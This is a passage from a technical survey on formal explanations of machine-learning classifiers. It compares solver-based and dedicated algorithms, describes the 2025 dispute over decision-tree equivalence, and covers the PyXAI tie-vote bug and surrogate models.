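On Breast Cancer, the smallest explanations were a quarter as long as the minimal ones and took a small fraction of the time to compute. On FICO HELOC, they took longer to compute than the minimal ones, although the paper describes the method as faster overall. The comparison favours the new method because the deletion loop ran the verifier on the whole model for every check, when it could have used the separate ranges too.

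Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per feature reduced the time on CREDIT to 5 seconds and the average explanation size to 2.7 features. But only 31% of those explanations guaranteed the class, so many of them were short because they left out features needed for that guarantee.

### Whether the extra search is worth it

Trying features in a good order can give much of the benefit of computing a smallest explanation. On CREDIT, the loop produced explanations of almost exactly the smallest size when it tried the least sensitive features first. Audemard and colleagues ran the loop for majoritary reasons in 50 random orders and kept the shortest result. The majoritary reasons they kept were slightly shorter than the minimal abductive explanations from a single run, even though majoritary reasons can contain redundant features.

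For neural networks and forests, repeating the loop is therefore usually a better use of time than looking for a guaranteed smallest explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues also questioned the overall advantage of smallest explanations. For linear classifiers with two classes, sorting the losses is enough to find a smallest explanation, so there is no reason to accept a longer one.

For decision trees, finding a smallest explanation requires a solver, while finding a minimal one doesn't. The solver's task is still fairly simple because the blocking sets are available from the start, so a single MaxSAT problem replaces the rounds of proposals and counterexamples. The problem has one hard clause per blocking set and one soft clause per feature.

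A program can often avoid calling the solver. An explanation must include a feature from every blocking set, so if three blocking sets share no features, every explanation has at least three features. In the tic-tac-toe tree from earlier, {3} and {5} are two such sets, so the loop's answer {3,5} is a smallest explanation. A program can run the loop in several orders, compare the size of the shortest result with this lower bound, and call the solver only if they differ.

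## The two routes compared on the same models, and errors in explanation software

Both dedicated polynomial-time algorithms and general solvers can compute explanations for decision trees, linear classifiers and monotonic classifiers. Few published timings compare the two on the same model, probably because researchers have little reason to write a solver encoding once a polynomial-time algorithm exists. We can still work out much of the difference from the steps each method takes.

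The two routes should take similar time on decision trees, because the search from the root and the Horn formula both take linear time per check. For linear classifiers, the slack rule replaces a linear program with an addition and a comparison. The gap in running time could be largest for monotonic classifiers. A solver needs the whole classifier encoded as constraints, and if the classifier is a neural network, the solver may have to branch over many ReLUs to prove something that the polynomial-time algorithm can check by running the classifier twice.

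The experiments on neural additive models in the previous section come closest to comparing the two routes directly. The method that used the additive structure was much faster than the deletion loop with a general verifier on the Breast Cancer dataset, but slower on FICO HELOC. The comparison with compilation is clearer, since the compiler for Bayesian networks could not process most of the naive Bayes classifiers that the dedicated algorithm explained in microseconds.

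The two routes also work well together, as in the SAT-based listing of explanations for monotonic classifiers. In the experiments by Marques-Silva and colleagues, a decision on PimaMono had 9.09 explanations on average. Listing them took 16.36 seconds, all but 0.075 of which were spent running the classifier.

### The dispute over decision trees

In 2025, two groups disagreed about whether it makes sense to turn a decision tree into a minimised formula before asking questions about it.

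McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call different trees *predictively equivalent* if they compute the same function. For example, a tree for x₁ ∧ x₂ can test either feature first. The order of the tests matters when data are missing. If x₁ is unknown and x₂ = 0, a program following the tree that tests x₁ first cannot get past the root, while the tree that tests x₂ first immediately gives 0.

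McTavish and colleagues use a formula that doesn't depend on the order in which a tree tests features. For each class, they join the paths to that class with OR. The Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s, then finds all the prime implicants and selects a smallest set of them that covers the same inputs. Any term of the formula that an instance satisfies is an explanation without redundant features. McTavish and colleagues acknowledge that polynomial-time algorithms for such explanations already existed. Their approach needs little further computation to find explanations once it has computed the formula.

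They used the formulas to count how many near-optimal trees are really different. The table covers trees of depth at most 3 whose training objective (the error plus a penalty per leaf) was within 0.02 of the best possible.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless last tests | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
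| Wisconsin | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

The duplicates distort any measure of feature importance that averages over all good trees, because a function with many equivalent trees counts many times. When each feature was missing with 50% probability, the formulas also gave a prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree did.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, don't dispute these findings, but they object that the formula is unnecessary and can be exponentially large. They prove the claim about size by constructing a tree with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes. When every feature is 1, the class can change only if the last feature changes or if both features in one of the r pairs change. An explanation must therefore fix the last feature and one feature from each pair, so there are 2ʳ explanations, each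 a prime implicant.

They timed the formula on these trees with SymPy, the Python library that McTavish and colleagues had used, and with their own prototype, which only lists the prime implicants.

| Nodes | Features | Prime implicants of class 1 | Time to list prime implicants | Time to minimise with SymPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7 | 22 | 0.01 s | 0.13 s |
| 27 | 9 | 46 | 0.07 s | 0.57 s |
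| 33 | 11 | 94 | 0.84 s | 39.6 s |
| 39 | 13 | 190 | 11.3 s | 2,789 s |
| 45 | 15 | 382 | 161 s | stopped after 150,000 s |
| 57 | 19 | 1,534 | 64,459 s | not run |

The direct algorithms need no formula. A tree can make a prediction despite missing values exactly when the known values pass the sufficiency check, so handling missing data is nearly the same problem as computing explanations. To test whether two trees are equivalent, the algorithm takes each path of the first tree and looks for a path of the second that has a different class and compatible conditions. If it finds one, the trees differ because some input follows both paths; otherwise they are equivalent. The test runs in time polynomial in the sizes of the trees.

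| Nodes | Features | One sufficiency check | One abductive explanation | Equivalence of two trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,203 | 401 | 0.005 s | 1.71 s | 3.7 s |
| 3,003 | 1,001 | 0.032 s | 27.0 s | 57.1 s |
| 6,003 | 2,001 | 0.126 s | 225 s | 469 s |

The largest tree has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prime implicants, so no program could list them all. The direct times could probably be much lower. Doubling the tree made a check take about four times as long, because the program walks up every path separately. With a single search from the root, doubling the tree would only about double the time.

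The first table somewhat exaggerates the problem at small sizes. The 18-hour runtime for producing 1,534 short terms is due as much to the simple Python prototype as to exponential growth. The trees are also worst cases by design. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev expect formula minimisation to fail on a published tree with 161 nodes and 20 real-valued features, but their experiments cover only the constructed trees.

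The two sets of results are compatible. A binary tree of depth 3 contains at most seven tests, which corresponds to the first row of the table, where SymPy takes 0.13 seconds. McTavish and colleagues argued that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves. I see no advantage in the formula for larger trees, or for a single explanation of a tree of any size.

For a large collection of small trees such as the Wisconsin trees, however, removing duplicates takes 24,052 conversions, after which sorting groups identical formulas together. Comparing each tree with one representative of every function could take over 100 million pairwise tests, although running the trees on the training data first would rule out many pairs.

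Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also question whether the formulas identify equivalent trees reliably, because a function can have several shortest formulas. For example, "the three features are not all equal" can be written as (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₃ ∧ ¬x₁) or as (¬x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ x₁). If the program returned different formulas for two equivalent trees, it would wrongly treat the trees as different. McTavish and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the program sorts the prime implicants and always makes the same choices, and they say they inspected and tested SymPy's code for this. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that nobody has formally proved that the code does this, but they report no case in which SymPy went wrong. Comparing the complete lists of prime implicants would avoid the problem, since each function has only one such list.

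The disagreement has since narrowed. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, McTavish and colleagues have published a linear-time algorithm of their own for predictions with missing data.

### Constraints, time limits and access to the model

Solvers have a clear advantage when the question changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes them as a principled way to impose domain constraints, which in practice means adding clauses and running the same program again. A dedicated algorithm needs a new argument for each new kind of constraint. For a tree that classifies animals, the Horn-clause method can handle the rule that elephants have no wings, but not the rule that every animal in the data has wings or legs. Enough rules of the second kind can make the check hard.

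The same goes for new types of explanation. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* uses one logic-programming framework to compute several types of explanation for both single trees and ensembles.

Dedicated algorithms have more predictable running times than solvers. Explaining a prediction of a monotonic classifier with 50 features takes at most 100 runs of the classifier, so timing one run gives a good estimate. Solver times can vary tenfold between instances of the same model, as with SMT on boosted trees. Published averages can hide this variation. For example, the random-forest results in the answer-set paper cover only the instances that the programs completed.

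The deletion loop keeps a sufficient set throughout, so its result still guarantees the class if a solver call times out or a user stops the loop early. An unfinished compilation, however, usually leaves nothing usable. For example, SymPy had produced no formula after almost 42 hours on a tree with 45 nodes.

Limited access to the model can rule out a method regardless of its speed. The algorithm for monotonic classifiers only has to run the classifier, so it would work on a model behind a web service. The slack rule needs the weights. Solvers and compilers need a complete description of the model, including details that rarely appear in a paper, such as whether a test is "below 5" or "at most 5" and which class is chosen in a tie.

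### The PyXAI case

A mistake about ties caused an error in PyXAI, a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues write in *PyXAI* that the library's explanations are faithful because it generates them from the model itself. In 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva tested this claim in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* by checking PyXAI's output against the standard definitions. They counted two kinds of failure separately: abductive explanations that didn't guarantee the class, and abductive or contrastive explanations that contained redundant features.

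The PyXAI team replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"* and conceded the first kind of failure for random forests with two classes. PyXAI had applied the wrong rule when the trees' votes were tied.

For example, suppose a forest has two trees, one that approves if x₁ = 1 and one that approves if x₂ = 1, and a tie means refusal. The applicant (1,1) is approved, and the only abductive explanation is {1,2}. An explainer that counts a tie as approval would report that feature 2 alone is sufficient, although the forest refuses (0,1). The team replied that such cases don't seem frequent in the study's results and would probably be rarer with more trees. They have fixed the bug. A two-class forest can tie only if it has an even number of trees, as with the common choice of 100.

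The team attributes most of the other discrepancies, which it calls numerous, to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions in the trees, such as "age over 30", whereas the study fixed features at the instance's exact values. The reply gives an example with a person's age A and vaccination status B, in which the class is positive if

(A > 5 and A ≤ 30) or (A > 5 and not B)

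For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the exact age guarantees the class, so the study's definition gives the single explanation {A}. PyXAI gives two explanations, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The second uses both features, so B would be redundant under the study's definition. But the second also covers unvaccinated 60-year-olds, whom the first doesn't cover.

PyXAI's version can be more useful. If the model decides who may receive a medicine that children must not have, a doctor will notice the mistake from "over 5" but not from "age 25". If a contrastive explanation is only "change the age", the patient can't tell from it that turning 26 would make no difference.

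This defence works for redundant features but not for insufficient explanations. If a set of conditions guarantees the class, then fixing the same features at the instance's exact values also guarantees it, because those values satisfy the conditions. The percentage of insufficient explanations is therefore the fairer measure of PyXAI's errors, and it is the one the team accepted as evidence of a bug.

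The reply also attributes two wrong contrastive explanations to a missing *domain theory*, the rules that connect the conditions. Without the rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5, a solver may treat the two conditions as independent and give an explanation based on someone who is over 30 but not over 5. The team says PyXAI gives correct answers in both cases when the domain theory is included, as it should be. Still, experts on formal explanations ran the library without it, so ordinary users could make the same mistake.

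### Checking the code

Marques-Silva warned in 2022 that programmers can implement a correct algorithm incorrectly. He suggested writing the algorithm in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, then extracting executable code from the verified version. By 2024, according to his later survey, this work covered monotonic classifiers.

Monotonic classifiers are a natural place to start verifying explanation software. The algorithm is a short loop that treats the classifier as a black box, so there is no encoding to verify. The certificate covers only the loop, not the assumption that the classifier is monotonic.

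Certifying a solver-based explainer is harder because it has more parts. Many SAT solvers can output a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, and a small independent program can check it. But this proof doesn't show that the formula represents the forest correctly. If the encoding misrepresents the forest's rule for ties, the explanation can be wrong even though the proof is correct.

Some encoding errors are easy to catch without a proof assistant. Whenever the solver returns a counterexample, the explainer can run the real classifier on it. If the class hasn't changed, the encoding is wrong. Missing a real counterexample is more dangerous because it produces a false guarantee. Testing random inputs that agree with the explanation can expose such an error but can't rule it out. Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that the guarantees of formal explanations only matter if developers can check the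 explainers for bugs.

### Explaining a simpler model instead

If a model is too hard to explain, researchers can train a simpler *surrogate* to imitate it and explain the surrogate instead. In the work Marques-Silva surveyed in 2022, the surrogate was a random forest that approximated a neural network near the instance being explained. He noted that nobody had shown the resulting explanations to be accurate enough for the network, and *FAME* (2026) likewise states that the guarantee for a surrogate's explanations need not hold for the original model.

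An explanation that is correct for a surrogate can be false for the original model even when the two models agree on most inputs. Suppose the surrogate for the lender's rule x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) approves everyone with a steady income (x₁ = 1). It agrees with the lender on seven of the eight possible applicants. Its explanation for approving (1,1,1) is {1}, which is correct for the surrogate but false for the lender, who refuses (1,0,0). The explanation covers four applicants, including (1,0,0), so the error rate among them is 25%, twice the rate over all eight.

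A surrogate's explanation, like a heuristic explainer's output, can still be a starting point for the deletion loop, but only if the original model is small enough for a solver to check the explanation against it.

The other option is to make the decisions with a model that is easy to explain. Marques-Silva thinks proposals to replace complex models with interpretable ones have been largely discredited, citing among other evidence the redundant tests on the paths of decision trees. This redundancy is a good reason not to present the path as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out using a tree and shortening the path with the deletion loop.

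The loss in accuracy depends on the data. McTavish and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-optimised single trees came close to the accuracy of tree ensembles, which are often the best models for tabular data. They also cite evidence that simple trees are competitive when outcomes are noisy, as in predicting whether someone will be arrested again.

A smaller change is to stay within a hard family but choose a model that solvers can handle more easily. The rule ensembles described earlier, with weights rounded to one decimal place, were much faster to explain than boosted trees with their original weights. They were also less accurate, by one percentage point on tabular data and 2.4 points on MNIST.

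Harder image tasks have no comparable substitute. Developers can train a neural network so that verifiers can prove more about it. But *FAME* cites work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which even networks trained this way had provably safe regions spanning only a few pixels.
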